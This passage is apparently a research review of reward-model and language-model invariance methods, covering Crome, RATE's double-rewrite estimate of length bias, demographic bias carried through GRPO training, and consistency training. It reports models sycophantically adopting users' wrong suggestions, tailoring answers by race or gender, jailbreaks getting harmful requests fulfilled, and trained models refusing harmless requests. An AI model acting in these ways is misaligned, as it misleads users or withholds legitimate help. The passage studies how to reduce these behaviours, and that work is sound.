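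The tests mostly measure accuracy, including on altered inputs. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs, one version of Crome chose the better answer 87.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary reward model and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier augmentation method. Most of the gain over RRM came from questions about safety and reasoning. On reWordBench, which alters the same inputs without changing their meaning, Crome did best on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration. But the alterations reduced its accuracy by 19.8% in relative terms, nearly as much as RRM's 21.5%. Most of Crome's lead on the altered inputs was therefore already present on the original inputs.

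Srivastava and colleagues also tested a mild form of optimisation, in which a language model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks one. With 4 answers, GPT-4 judged Crome's pick better in 28% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about two-thirds of the cases where GPT-4 had a preference, whatever the value of $N$, though its share should grow with $N$ if it were more resistant to optimisation. Training a language model against the reward would be a harder test of that resistance.

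### Rewriting twice

Before removing a length bias, a developer should measure it. Comparing the average rewards of long and short answers doesn't isolate the bias, since long answers may be better in other ways. Having a language model rewrite each answer at another length avoids that problem, but the rewriter also changes things other than length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, rewrite each answer twice and compare the two rewrites. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be answer $y$ rewritten to have attribute value $w$. For an answer that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

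$$r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - r\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big).$$

Both texts have now passed through the rewriter, so its side effects should cancel.

In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. The researchers added typos only to reviews that start with a vowel. When GPT-4o changed the opening of one such review, it also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Changing the opening back left the reward at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

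The proof that this works assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute. Both assumptions are plausible for typos but doubtful for length, since a rewriter that lengthens an answer may add facts and one that shortens it may drop them. These changes don't cancel, so the estimate includes the effect of the added or removed content as well as the effect of length.

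Even so, for several leading reward models, the estimated effect of length was much smaller than the simple comparison suggested. Reber and colleagues conclude that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of measurement. They studied only the reward models, and acknowledge that it is unclear how the effect would carry over to a language model trained against the reward.

### From a biased reward to biased answers

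Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced a bias through to the trained model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They first scored identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. Scores averaged about 0.24 higher under the white and male versions.

This constant preference is harmless in training because the method used, GRPO, compares only answers to the same prompt. Apart from the constant, answers scored higher under the version of the prompt they had been written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This smaller effect is harmful because it rewards the language model for tailoring its answers to the group. Training a small model against this reward for 1,000 steps made the answers more helpful but also increased the differences between groups.

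Demir and colleagues tried four remedies. The most direct one penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on multiple-choice tests, but in longer answers the model inserted short demographic remarks. The most successful remedy compares rewards under a single prompt. Let $y$ and $y'$ be answers to the prompts $x$ and $x'$, and let $\tau$ swap words such as "she" and "he". The method penalises

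$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2 .$$

The arbitrary constants cancel because each difference involves only one prompt. Three language models acting as judges rated this method's answers the most even-handed, and the gain in reward was similar to that of ordinary training. But all four remedies only slowed the growth of bias. None restored the invariance of the starting model, which was even-handed but unhelpful.

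The study also identifies prompts for which the attribute should change the answer. Of 2,582 prompt pairs, 1,737 should get the same answer, such as requests for cooking instructions. Another 379 should get different answers, such as requests for lists of notable female or male film-makers, and either approach was acceptable for the rest. Applying the penalty only to pairs that should get the same answer preserved the quality of answers to those that should get different ones.

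The studies of reward models differ in what they measured:

| Study | Invariance of the reward | Accuracy on shifted data | Behaviour after training against the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Length ranking only | No separate test of the reward model | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues (CausalRM) | Yes, for length | Yes | Yes |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Indirectly, through altered inputs | Yes | No, only selection among answers |
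| Reber and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Demir and colleagues | Yes, for race and gender | No | Yes |

### Consistency training

Developers can also train a language model for invariance without a reward model. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, want it to behave the same with and without an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that they like answer A. One version works on outputs. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then minimises

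$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{clean}} \mid x_{\text{cue}}),$$

so that it gives the same answer when the cue is present. The other version matches the model's internal activations over the part of the text that ends both prompts. Neither requires a causal graph or anybody to write correct answers.

The researchers tested the trained models on multiple-choice questions. The first two columns show how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

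| Model | Avoids the suggestion: before | After matching outputs / activations | Accuracy without a cue: before | After matching outputs / activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% / 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% / 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% / 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% / 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% / 87.8% |

The gains were large for the two Gemma models and small for Gemini, which already followed few suggestions. A model may also choose the suggested answer because it doesn't know the right one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which compares four consistency methods on five models, corrects for this by subtracting how often the model picks the same wrong answer without the suggestion. If a model picks that answer 30% of the time with the suggestion and 10% without it, the suggestion accounts for 20 percentage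 points.

Consistency training teaches a model to repeat whatever it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data on harmful requests for this reason. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that the training can worsen a model's existing misaligned behaviour.

A model can also learn to ignore too much. In a second experiment, the cue was a jailbreak, text such as a role-play that gets a model to fulfil a harmful request. Matching outputs reduced the success rate of such attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% in one test. But it also made the model answer fewer harmless requests that resemble attacks, 73% instead of 98%. Matching activations reduced that share only to 95%, but 52% of attacks still succeeded.

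Irpan and colleagues attribute part of the loss to how they chose the training settings. The training pairs are another likely cause, because the right response to every one was a refusal, just as no attachment changed an answer in Dong and Qin's invariance training. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests that look harmful, paired with proper answers, would reduce the unnecessary refusals.
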